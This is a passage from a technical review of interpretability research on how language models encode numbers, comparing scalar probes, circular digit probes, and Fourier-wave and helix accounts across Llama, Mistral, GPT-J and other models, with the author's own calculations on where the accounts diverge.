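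Cacioli also separated the contributions of size and digit structure. The logarithm of the number accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances, and digit count for 8% to 15%. Cacioli takes this to mean that digit structure is real but secondary, and offers it as a response to Levy and Geva's findings. But digit count is only how many digits a number has, so it is 3 for both 375 and 912. The comparison doesn't test digit circles because it ignores which digits the number contains.

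The choice of numbers would have made such a test difficult anyway. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upward, only the number 15 ends in a digit other than 0, so a units circle would barely have separated them. Cacioli had planned to look for repeating patterns in the distances if the smooth curves fitted badly, but they fitted well enough that Cacioli never ran the analysis. A good fit for size across three orders of magnitude does not rule out digit circles that affect smaller distances.

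A follow-up, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), finds extra jumps in distance between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100, on top of the logarithmic pattern. Numbers gain a digit at these points, so the jumps confirm that length has its own effect. They don't show whether the digits lie on circles either.

A model also doesn't necessarily use the logarithmic pattern where it is clearest. Cacioli pushed the Llama model's vectors along a direction for size while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this changed the model's choices about four times as much as pushing in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. The direction came from a probe with 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit. Such a probe can fit almost any set of targets perfectly, and its R²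 was 1.0 at every layer, so R² could not be used to identify the layer that encoded size best.

### Telling close numbers apart

Comparing pairs of numbers tests how precise these estimates are. Yuchi and colleagues used their probe to estimate both numbers in a pair and checked which estimate was larger. Across seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these comparisons were less accurate when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and no better than guessing when they were within about 15% of each other.

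Yuchi and colleagues report that the models themselves made no mistakes when comparing two numbers in the same notation, and that a probe trained directly on the comparison was usually more accurate than one that compared two estimates. The models must therefore have had finer information than the scalar probe extracted. When the notations differed, however, the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, although the comparison probe's accuracy exceeded 90%.

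The scalar estimates also depended heavily on the kind of text. A probe trained on ordinary numerals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. On numbers in scientific papers, R² for Mistral-7B fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. The researchers suggest that numbers with different roles in a text may occupy different parts of the vector space.

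Scalar probes show that hidden representations contain more information about a number's size than a linear readout could get from perfect digit circles. The model need not store size as a single quantity, because digits in a richer arrangement could give the same estimate. Scalar probes are also unsuitable for testing whether a vector identifies 375 rather than 376, since that difference has almost no effect on their training or scores.

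## Probing for one digit at a time

Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit of a number, and each probe predicts a position on a circle. For 375, one probe predicts where the 3 lies on a circle of hundreds digits, another where the 7 lies on a circle of tens digits, and a third where the 5 lies on a circle of units digits. A scalar probe has to identify 375 from a single estimate, so an error of 1 gives the wrong number.

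### How the circular probe works

The probe for digit i in base b is a matrix P with two rows. Training chooses the matrix that minimises

Σ ‖P h − circle_b(x_i)‖².

Here h is the hidden representation of a number x, x_i is the digit of x at the chosen place, circle_b(x_i) is that digit's point on a circle with b equally spaced positions, and the sum runs over all numbers in the training set. This is ordinary least squares, as for a scalar probe, but with two outputs. The first row of P estimates the cosine of the digit's angle, and the second the sine.

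The function atan2 then converts the two outputs into an angle. It uses the signs of both coordinates, so it can distinguish 3 from 7. The predicted digit is

b/(2π) × atan2(P h),

rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose the tens probe returns (−0.25, −0.80) for 375. The angle is about 253 degrees, and dividing by 36 gives 7.02, so the predicted digit is 7. The point need not lie exactly on the circle, because only its angle counts, and the angle can be off by up to 18 degrees before the digit changes. An angle of 350 degrees gives 9.7, which rounds to 10 and therefore means 0.

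Levy and Geva used 2,000 numbers, so base 10 needs four probes at each layer, one per digit. For 375, the probes should return 0, 3, 7 and 5. Joining the digits gives the predicted number, which counts as correct only if every digit is right.

The probes read the vector at the last token, which for 1375 in Llama 3 8B is "5". So for half the numbers in the test, attention has to bring in information about every digit except the last. In Mistral 7B, this is true of every number with more than one digit.

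### What the held-out numbers test

For each base, Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 randomly chosen numbers and tested them on the other 200. The split is essential because the vectors in both models have 4,096 entries, so each probe output has more weights than there are training examples. Least squares can then usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so high accuracy on the training numbers would not be evidence that the vectors encode digits.

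If 375 is among the held-out numbers, the probes can't have memorised its vector. They can predict its tens digit only if its vector has something in common with the vectors of other numbers with a 7 in the tens place, such as 71, 473 and 1978. Llama 3 8B's list of tokens does not supply this kind of shared structure.

The test is easier than it may sound, because the held-out numbers are a random tenth of the range. If 375 is held out, the training set will usually still contain 374, 376 and 475. It will also contain most of the 20 numbers that end in 75, so the probes have almost certainly been trained on a tens digit of 7 with a units digit of 5. Only the full combination of four digits is new. Holding out every number that ends in 75 would be a stricter test of whether the model encodes the two digits independently.

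### Accuracy in different bases

The same method can look for a number's digits in bases other than 10. For example, 375 is 3000 in base 5 and 101110111 in base 2. The table gives the share of held-out numbers for which the probes recovered every digit, first averaged over layer 3 onward and then for the best single layer. The second column gives the number of digits needed to write any number from 0 to 1999.

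| Base | Digits | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
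| 10 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 2000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Base 10 stands out in both models. Apart from base 5, no other base averages above 0.16. Levy and Geva treat these low scores as a natural baseline for the base-10 result.

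The comparison is slightly unfair to small bases, because they need more digits and one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. If errors in different digits were independent and equally common, an all-digit score of 0.2 in base 2 would mean that each of the eleven digits was right about 86% of the time, far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Bases 7 to 12 avoid this problem because they all need four digits. Under the same assumptions, per-digit accuracy works out to about 98% for base 10 and between 45% and 59% for the other five. Bases 13 and 14 do badly even though they need only three digits. Base 10 therefore does have an advantage, but measuring accuracy separately for each digit would describe it better than the all-digit score. In base 12, for example, the first digit is 0 for 1,728 of the 2,000 numbers, so a probe can get it right most of the time by always predicting 0.

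In Mistral 7B's best layer, the probes did almost as well in base 5 as in base 10, recovering all five base-5 digits for 98% of the numbers. Part of the reason must be that 5 divides 10, 25 divides 100 and so on, so the last base-5 digit depends only on the last decimal digit, and the last two base-5 digits depend only on the last two decimal digits. The same is true in base 2, which may explain why the probes did better in base 2 than in bases 3 and 6, even though base 2 needs the most digits.

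But a linear probe could not read base-5 digits from decimal digit circles alone. The numbers 370 and 375 both end in 0 in base 5, while their decimal units digits, 0 and 5, lie at opposite points of the units circle. The same is true of 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9, so the probe would have to map both digits in each pair to the same point. A linear map sends opposite points to opposite sides of a common centre, so it can merge a pair only by sending both points to that centre. Flattening the circle onto a line can merge one pair, but merging all five would collapse the whole circle to a point and make the pairs indistinguishable. The vectors must therefore hold further information about the digits, such as a second circle that goes around once every five numbers.

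### Why one large circle fails

With base 2000, a single circle covers the whole range, and the probes identified the right number less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva conclude that such a circle is too inaccurate for arithmetic.

This outcome is almost unavoidable because neighbours are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the predicted angle must be correct to within 0.09 degrees. Decimal digits are 36 degrees apart, which allows an error 200 times as large.

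The author calculated how much this matters, assuming that angular errors follow a bell curve. A probe that gets each decimal digit right about 98% of the time has a typical error of about 8 degrees. With errors of the same size on the large circle, the probe would typically be off by about 44 numbers and would pick the right one only about 0.9% of the time. The published averages round to 0.00, so the large circle may be somewhat less precise than the digit circles. But the low score does not show that the model lacks a circle for the whole range, because a circle as clean as the digit circles would also have scored poorly. The size of the angular errors would have been a better measure than the share of exact answers.

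However, spacing does not explain why probes do much worse in the smaller bases than in base 10. Digits are 40 degrees apart in base 9 and 51 degrees apart in base 7, so probes in those bases can tolerate larger errors than in base 10.

A different probe may still recover the whole number at once. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues report almost perfect accuracy on the vectors in the embedding matrix with a probe built for wave-like patterns.

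### Layers and number words

Accuracy varies considerably from layer to layer and is especially low before layer 3. Levy and Geva attribute the low early accuracy to numbers with several tokens, because the model takes a few layers to gather their digits at the last position. They therefore leave the early layers out of the averages.

In Mistral 7B's best layer, the base-10 probes made no mistakes on the 200 held-out numbers, but the true error rate could still be about 1%. Choosing the best of about thirty layers by their scores on those same numbers also slightly inflates this result and Llama 3 8B's 0.96. The averages of 0.91 and 0.92 are more reliable.

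Levy and Geva also tried the Llama 3 8B probes on numbers written as words, from "zero" to "fifty", without further training. Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6% (35 of the 51 words) in layer 14. The word "twenty-two" contains no numerals, so the probes can't have relied on the characters "22". The model seems to represent a number's digits in a partly similar way whether the number is written in numerals or words, at least in the middle layers.

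However, some English number words, such as "twenty-two", indicate both their tens and units digits, while "eleven" and "twelve" do not. Breaking down the results by word would show whether the model converts words into digits or mostly carries over the "two" in "twenty-two".

### Does the probe find a circle or create one?

A circular probe can succeed even if the digits do not form a circle in the model's own vectors, because success shows only that a linear map can place them on one. Suppose each of the ten digits had its own separate direction, and all the digits were equally far apart. A linear map could then send the digits to any ten points, including evenly spaced points on a circle in the right order, and the probe would work perfectly.

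One control would be to scramble the order of the digits around the circle, for example to 0, 4, 1, 8, 3 and so on. The circular order would come from the training labels if the probes did equally well, and from the model if they did much worse. The base-5 scores make this control more important because they suggest that the vectors contain more information about each digit than a single circle can represent.

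Principal component analysis offers a partial check because it uses no digit labels. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which Levy and Geva cite for the circular probe, used this analysis to plot how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent weekdays and months. Circles appeared in many layers but not all.

Levy and Geva plotted the vectors for 0 to 999 in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B in the same way. They saw two half circles, one for all the numbers and a smaller one at its edge for the numbers below 100, with values increasing clockwise along both. They take this as a sign that the hundreds and tens digits are circular. But a digit circle would place 9 next to 0, and the ends of a half circle are far apart. The plot fits a value encoding just as well, because principal component analysis often bends a smooth line of values into an arch.

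A second plot is more persuasive. It shows the average layer 5 vector for each tens digit. Averaging over all numbers that share a tens digit largely cancels the influence of the hundreds and units digits. The ten averages form a circular pattern. This makes it plausible that the model represents the tens digit on a circle, but the plot has only ten points from one layer, and there is no measurement of how evenly they are spaced.

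If a model represents digits on a circle, noise should make a probe mostly mistake a digit for one of its neighbours. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found no such pattern in Ouro, a model that passes a text through the same layers several times. The study turned 77 questions into sets of ten copies that differed only in the last digit of one number. A probe trained on such sets could still read that digit from the end of the prompt, well after the number itself. Its wrong predictions were off by 3.8 on average, compared with 3.7 for random guesses. If every mistake had been a neighbour on the circle, the average would have been about 1.8, even counting 0 and 9 as 9 apart.

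The digit was also spread across more than a few dimensions. Probes limited to the first one to four principal components read it with an accuracy of 0.21 to 0.45, while probes using 256 components reached 0.93 to 0.97. This is consistent with separately encoded digits but not with a dominant circular encoding. However, the probes tested information that the model had moved from the number to other token positions, and the encoding at the number's own last token may be different.

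The format may also change with depth. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) looked for the last digit of a count in several recent open models. At the earliest points in the network, the probe predicted a neighbouring digit 27% to 79% of the time, as expected from a smooth encoding of the count. These errors became rarer in the second half of the network, where the probe predicted the correct digit 33% to 42% of the time in the two gpt-oss models and 61% to 85% of the time in Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed below about 22%.

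### Circular probes compared with other probes

The usual alternative to a circular probe is a classifier with one set of weights for each digit, which predicts the digit with the highest score. As *Convergent Evolution* (2026) points out, such a classifier can use nine dimensions to separate ten digits, while a circular probe uses only two. If the classifier does clearly better, those two dimensions leave out usable information.

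Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared both types on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave it sums of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000 and probed the vector at the equals sign, just before the answer. They decoded only the hundreds digit of the answer, because that digit was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 mistakes the model made on 319,972 sums.

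Their data consisted of 800 sums, with correct and incorrect answers about equally common, and they used 70% for training. Four kinds of probe predicted the hundreds digit that the model was about to write:

| Probe | How it predicts the digit | Accuracy in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one number, rounded | low in every layer |
| Circular | angle in a plane | about 92% |
| Logistic | highest of ten linear scores | about 92% |
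| MLP | ten scores after a layer of 512 neurons | about 92% |

Sun and colleagues take the circular probe's success with so few weights as evidence that the model encodes digits on a circle. But their data can't show a complete circle. Both operands are at least 100, so the hundreds digit of the sum is never 0 or 1, and the eight remaining digits could lie on an open arc. The hundreds digit is also a rough measure of the answer's size, so an encoding of the answer's value could produce the same arc.

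The linear probe's failure doesn't rule out a value encoding either, because a prediction must fall within 0.5 of the correct digit to round to it. The author calculates that even an R² of 0.9 for the digits 2 to 9 would give the right digit only about half the time.

The circular probe fell behind the logistic and MLP probes in harder settings. On word problems with each step written as an equation, it reached about 85% accuracy, while the other two reached about 92%. When the model wrote out its reasoning freely, the best accuracies were 66% for the circular probe, 85% for the MLP probe and 87% for the logistic probe. The plane the circular probe found evidently captures only part of the information about the digit.

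The logistic probe's success in the last layers is unsurprising. Gemma 2 2B outputs one digit at a time, and it computes a linear score for each digit by multiplying its final vector by the unembedding matrix. The probe also computes one linear score per digit, so it only has to learn something close to what the model already does.

### Digit probes as error detectors

More surprisingly, the probes could also read the correct hundreds digit with over 90% accuracy, although the model got about half the sums wrong. Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were finding the two operands in the vector and adding them. At layer 5, MLP probes recovered the operands' individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct answer did not work well until much deeper in the network, so access to the operands was not enough for a probe to compute the answer. The researchers cautiously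 conclude that the later layers hold partial, noisy information about the correct result, which a probe can refine and the model sometimes fails to use.

Two probes can then detect mistakes. One predicts the digit the model will write, the other predicts the correct digit, and a disagreement signals an error. Sun and colleagues compared this method, using circular, logistic or MLP probes, with detectors trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones. Most of the methods exceeded 90% accuracy in the later layers, and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests on Phi-3, a Microsoft model with a different tokenizer, gave similar results.

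These figures depend on a test set in which half the answers are wrong. In ordinary use, Gemma 2 2B gets only about 1.4% of such sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, a detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch 133 of the 140 mistakes but also flag 493 correct answers, so only about one in five of its warnings would be justified.

The detectors also worked outside plain sums. Without retraining, they were about 85% accurate on the word problems written as equations, and a detector trained on a wider range of sums was 72% accurate on free-form reasoning. Of 685 steps from the word problems, the detector flagged 178 real mistakes and 22 correct steps. The researchers then prompted the model to redo each flagged step, trying five different wordings. The prompts fixed at most 11.8% of the mistakes, and four of the five left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Telling the model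 that a step looks wrong rarely helps it recover the correct digit, even where a probe can read that digit.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) suggests why models miss errors that probes can detect. In four smaller models, attention heads in the middle layers check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface, but the models do most of the arithmetic in higher layers. The check therefore comes before the correct result is fully available.

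## Digit circles compared with waves and helices over the whole number

The circular probes assume that a model first splits a number into digits. Several studies describe the same kind of vector without that step. In their account, a model encodes a number through whole-number waves, which are pairs

wave_T(n) = [cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)]

computed from the entire number n with a fixed period T. Each time n grows by 1, the point turns by 360/T degrees, and after T steps it is back where it started. With a period of 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 375 lies at 75 × 3.6 = 270 degrees, in the same place as 75, 175 and 275.

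Waves suit addition because adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. For 375 + 248, the period-100 angles are 270 and 172.8 degrees. Their sum, less one full turn, is 82.8 degrees, which is the angle of 23, the last two digits of the answer, 623. This sum already includes the carry from the units. On digit circles, adding the angles of the tens digits 7 and 4 gives 1 instead of 2, so the model has to add the carry separately.

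### Waves in the scores for an answer

The evidence for such waves in pretrained language models begins with Zhou, Fu and colleagues' *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They further trained GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add two numbers up to 260, until it solved 99.74% of new problems. They then multiplied the output of each attention and MLP layer by the unembedding to see which answers that layer promotes.

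For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised the scores of numbers spread over the whole range, such as all the even ones. A Fourier transform measures such patterns by rewriting a list of values, here one score for each number, as a sum of waves with different periods. A tall spike at period 10 means that the scores strongly repeat every ten numbers. In GPT-2-XL, the spikes among the short periods were at about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the model's embedding vectors had spikes at the same periods.

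Zhou and colleagues tested the two kinds of wave by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. Their cutoff corresponds to a period of about 10.4, so "low frequency" in the table covers everything slower than the period-10 wave.

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

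Without the MLPs' low frequencies, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually ended in the right digit. Without the attention layers' high frequencies, they were off by less than 6. The low frequencies evidently set the answer's approximate size, and the high frequencies determine the exact number within that range.

These results also weaken the argument from mistakes. A model that gets the fast waves right and the slow ones wrong will miss by a multiple of 10, as will a model that misreads one stored digit. Zhou and colleagues found that multiples of 10 made up 93% of errors in the older open model GPT-J, 73% in Microsoft's Phi-2, and 100% in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They take the pattern in the OpenAI models as a hint of waves, while Levy and Geva take a similar pattern in GPT-4o as a hint of digits.

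The spikes can't decide between the two accounts either. Waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 all complete a whole number of turns every ten numbers, so their values depend only on the units digit. They show that models encode that digit in more detail than one circle would, which also explains how the base-5 probes could work: the second circle they needed is the wave with period 5. (A spike alone doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the residue, as *Convergent Evolution* shows.)

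### A helix for the numbers below 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined waves with a value encoding. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Their formula for the vector of a number a is

h(a) ≈ C · [a, wave_2(a), wave_5(a), wave_10(a), wave_100(a)],

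where C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. With a single wave, the points would climb like a spiral staircase, turning as they rise, so the paper calls the general form a helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because of spikes in GPT-J's vectors, though the spike at 2 appeared when they analyzed 360 numbers and vanished with 361. They chose the period 100 partly for its large magnitude and partly because people count in base ten. A wave with this period completes only one cycle over the numbers below 100, so the data can't show that it repeats.

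To test whether the models use the helix, they ran a model on one sum, such as 15 + 20, and then again with a different first number. In the second run they replaced the vector at the first number with the vector that the formula gives for 15, and measured how much the score of the original answer, 35, rose. For comparison, they also tried the model's own vector for 15, a version of it reduced to nine principal components, the waves without the linear term, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a. The table gives the largest rise that each substitute produced at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise from the model's own vector. A value above 100% means the substitute raised the score more than the model's own vector did.

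| Task | Helix | Waves only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For a + b, the helix came closest to the model's own vector, and the waves alone did nearly as well. Removing the helix's directions from the vector hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. For three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than nine principal components, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the vectors probably contain structure it misses.

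Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both operands to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs from layer 19 onward convert that helix into scores for answers. How the neurons combine two angles into one remains unknown. In Llama 3.1 8B, a helix for the sum described the last token's vector less well than in the other two models, and they think this model probably uses a modified method.

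GPT-J's addition errors are consistent with a helix over the whole number. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, usually too low. Dropped carries do not seem to explain this, because carries were not significantly more common in the sums where the answer was 10 too low than in the other errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last step, because GPT-J's scores for possible answers follow a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, so 98 and 118 also score high when the answer is 108.

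*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) extends the list of periods, finding waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama. It also finds 28 MLP neurons that use these waves to compute sums, in clusters that each handle one period. The last three periods are ten times the first three, so the model may encode the tens place in as much detail as the units.

### Probes built from waves

If number vectors consist of waves, a probe that fits waves should read them better than one that fits a straight line. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this on the embedding matrices of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which all have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. Their probe reduces a number's vector to 100 dimensions and compares the result with a template for each of the 1,000 integers. The templates come from a fixed set of sines and cosines, so the probe has one even for integers absent from its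 training data.

In each of twenty rounds, the researchers held out a different twentieth of the numbers and tested whether the probe could pick the right integer from all 1,000. The paper gives most accuracies only in a chart, but it lists the four numbers the probe misread in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (0, 4, 977 and 999), which puts accuracy for that model at 99.6%. Accuracy was zero on random vectors and on the real vectors in shuffled order. Probes for n, its logarithm and its binary digits all did worse than the wave probe.

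Adjusting the four misread vectors until the probe read them correctly cut the model's error rate on additions with those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the model uses the pattern the probe detects.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require clean waves in the embedding matrix, though the model could still form them in later layers.

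The follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), moved from the embedding matrix to the hidden representations of numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records. Across all layers of six models, wave probes identified held-out numbers with more than 80% accuracy in all but two cases and more than 90% in most. Nearly all the weak results came from the first and last layers. In longer numbers, which take several tokens, a probe could also recover the previous three-digit piece from the last token's vector with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell steeply beyond three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth piece back. Since the probe recovers these pieces one at a time, the result looks more like a digit-wise encoding in base 1000 than a wave over the whole number.

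Štefánik and colleagues describe number representations as almost perfectly universal and broadly interchangeable. They compared eight models from three families and found that the pattern of similarities among number vectors matched more closely than it did for other tokens. All eight models also shared the same 63 strongest frequencies, though the researchers chose 63 because it was the largest count that gave perfect agreement. They tested interchange only within individual models, and did not move a number's vector from one family into another. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer worked on most of the others, and in all six models probed, probes trained on every layer but one came close to 100% accuracy on most missing layers. All three families give each integer below 1,000 its own token, which limits how widely the similarity has been tested. The study also excluded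 models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, so OLMo 2 32B, which is an exception to the pattern, did not count against universality.

### Where the two codes coincide

The following comparison is the author's own calculation. It treats each code as exact unless it mentions noise.

For the units digit, the circle for n mod 10 and the wave with period 10 give the same points, because adding 10 to n takes the wave through one full turn and leaves the digit unchanged. The codes differ from the tens place upward, where a digit circle stays still until its digit changes and then jumps by 36 degrees, while a wave moves a little with every number.

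| Number | Tens circle | Period-100 wave | Hundreds circle | Period-1000 wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 252° | 252° | 108° | 133.2° |
| 375 | 252° | 270° | 108° | 135° |
| 379 | 252° | 284.4° | 108° | 136.44° |
| 380 | 288° | 288° | 108° | 136.8° |
| 399 | 324° | 356.4° | 108° | 143.64° |
| 400 | 0° | 0° | 144° | 144° |

The numbers 370 and 379 share a point on the tens circle, but on the wave they are 32.4 degrees apart, and 379 is close to 380.

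A probe for the tens digit can nevertheless succeed on the wave. Rotating the plane back by 16.2 degrees centres each group of ten on its digit's target. The numbers 370 to 379 then run from 235.8 to 268.2 degrees, within 16.2 degrees of the target for 7 at 252 degrees. The probe's margin is 18 degrees, so it decodes all ten as 7. Least squares finds this rotation during training.

For hundreds, the wave with period 1000 spreads each group of a hundred numbers over 35.64 degrees, or 17.82 degrees on either side of the centre. Every number falls within the margin, but 399 and 400 are only 0.18 degrees inside it. A probe could therefore reach perfect accuracy on noiseless vectors with either code, so high digit-probe scores alone don't show that the model encodes each digit separately.

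A helix would also fit a model that stored separate digits nearly as well as one that stored waves, because the period-100 wave explains 97% of the variance of a perfect tens circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalised helix with periods 10, 100 and so on, although strictly this is true only of the units digit.

Even an edit can give the same result under both codes. Turning the tens circle of 375 by 180 degrees moves it from 252 to 72 degrees, the angle of the digit 2, giving 325. Turning the period-100 wave by 180 degrees moves it from 270 to 90 degrees, the angle of 25, also giving 325. For the hundreds digit, a half turn gives 875 under both codes. A half turn adds 5 to the digit, modulo 10, in both cases, so Levy and Geva's half-turn edits of these two digits can't distinguish the codes.

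### Measurements that would separate them

Noise should produce different patterns of probe errors on a digit circle than on a wave. Suppose a probe's angles have a typical error of 8 degrees. On a digit circle, it would misread about 2% of tens digits, whatever the units digit. On a wave, it would misread about 18% overall, with 41% misread for numbers ending in 0 or 9 but only 3% for those ending in 4 or 5. Errors in the hundreds digit on a wave would mostly fall within about twenty numbers of a boundary, such as the one between 399 and 400. Sorting a digit probe's existing mistakes by the digits to the right of the one it reads would be enough to tell the two codes apart.

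The model itself might not make these errors. It could read the units digit first, subtract 3.6 degrees for each unit from the period-100 angle, and recover the full 18-degree margin for the tens. A linear probe can't do this subtraction, because the correction is a rotation that depends on another digit. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes FoNE, an artificial encoding designed to represent a number by base-10 sines and cosines of its whole value.

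A more direct test is to find the plane that holds the tens digit and plot the numbers from 370 to 379 separately, to see whether they sit on one spot or drift apart. Levy and Geva's plot of the tens digit averages over these numbers, so a wave would have produced the same ten evenly spaced points.

Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to this test with GPT-J. They fitted a helix with period 100 to all numbers below 100 that do not end in 3, then projected the numbers that do into the same space. Each landed roughly where it would fall on a smooth curve, with 93 between 89 and 95. On a digit circle, 93 would have coincided with 95. This favours a wave, but the evidence is a plot from one layer, with no measurement of the drift. The helix's linear term also points partly in the same direction as its period-100 sine, so a separate direction for value could have caused some of the drift.

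A Fourier transform could also distinguish a tens-digit circle from a wave over the whole number, if someone looked for small peaks. A pure wave of period 100 has a single peak at that period. A tens-digit circle jumps each time the digit changes, which would add peaks at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, each roughly a tenth as tall as the main one.

Levy and Geva's scores can be used to test whether the probes read the hundreds digit from a period-1000 wave, although the paper does not present them that way. In base 1000, the last "digit" of a number is its residue modulo 1000, and its circle is the period-1000 wave. In Llama 3 8B's best layer, the base-10 probes recovered all digits for 96% of the held-out numbers, so they misread the hundreds digit at most 4% of the time. If they had read it from a period-1000 wave with bell-shaped noise, the typical error could not have exceeded 1.8 degrees,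 or five numbers on the circle. A probe for the wave should then have recovered the exact residue for at least 8% of the numbers, about 16 out of 200, but the base-1000 probes got at most one number right in any layer.

That counts against a period-1000 wave as the source of Llama 3 8B's hundreds digit. The comparison is imperfect, because the base-1000 probe must also distinguish the thousands digits 0 and 1, which are only 0.36 degrees apart on its circle. Mistral 7B's best base-1000 score was 14%, so this is possible. A linear probe could not have reached that score from separate digits, because they would let it place a number on the period-1000 wave only to the nearest hundred, and it would find the exact residue about 1% of the time. At least one layer of Mistral 7B therefore holds information that combines the digits, and a whole-number wave is one candidate.

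The tens digit needs the same comparison in base 100, which Levy and Geva did not try. Editing the units digit would also help distinguish digit circles from waves. If the model uses digit circles, rotating the units circle by half a turn changes 375 to 370 and leaves the tens digit alone. If it uses waves, the edited units plane matches numbers ending in 0 while the period-100 wave still matches 75, so 370 and 380 fit equally well. About half of the edits that successfully change the units digit should then also move the number into the neighbouring group of ten.

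### How a helix represents size

Digit circles alone give a poor linear estimate of a number's size, but the helix includes a term that is linear in the number, n. With this term, the model can compare 375 with 900 by subtracting one vector from the other along the term's direction. In GPT-J, the first principal component of the vectors for 0 to 99 is nearly linear in n, but it jumps at 100, so one straight line does not cover longer numbers. The distances between vectors also grow more slowly than the differences in value, which fits the compressed scale that Cacioli found in other models.

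A slow wave can also put numbers in order without a linear term, because a cosine only falls over the first half of its period. With a period of 2000, it falls from 0.38 at 375 to −0.95 at 900. Used as a scalar probe for the numbers from 0 to 999, this cosine would reach an R² of 0.986 by the author's calculation, which is in the range that researchers often report as evidence for a value encoding. A period of 1000 would not work, because each value of the cosine would occur twice. The best linear estimate from its sine and cosine together would have an R² of only about 0.61.

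The slow waves are imprecise. The cosine with period 2000 changes by just 0.003 between 375 and 376, so a model would need the faster waves or the digits to tell neighbouring numbers apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same limit in a straight line fitted to GPT-J's vectors. The line fitted the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but adding numbers by their positions on it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Neither they nor Zhou and colleagues tested whether models use the linear term or the slow waves to compare two numbers.

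## Successor heads identified from model weights

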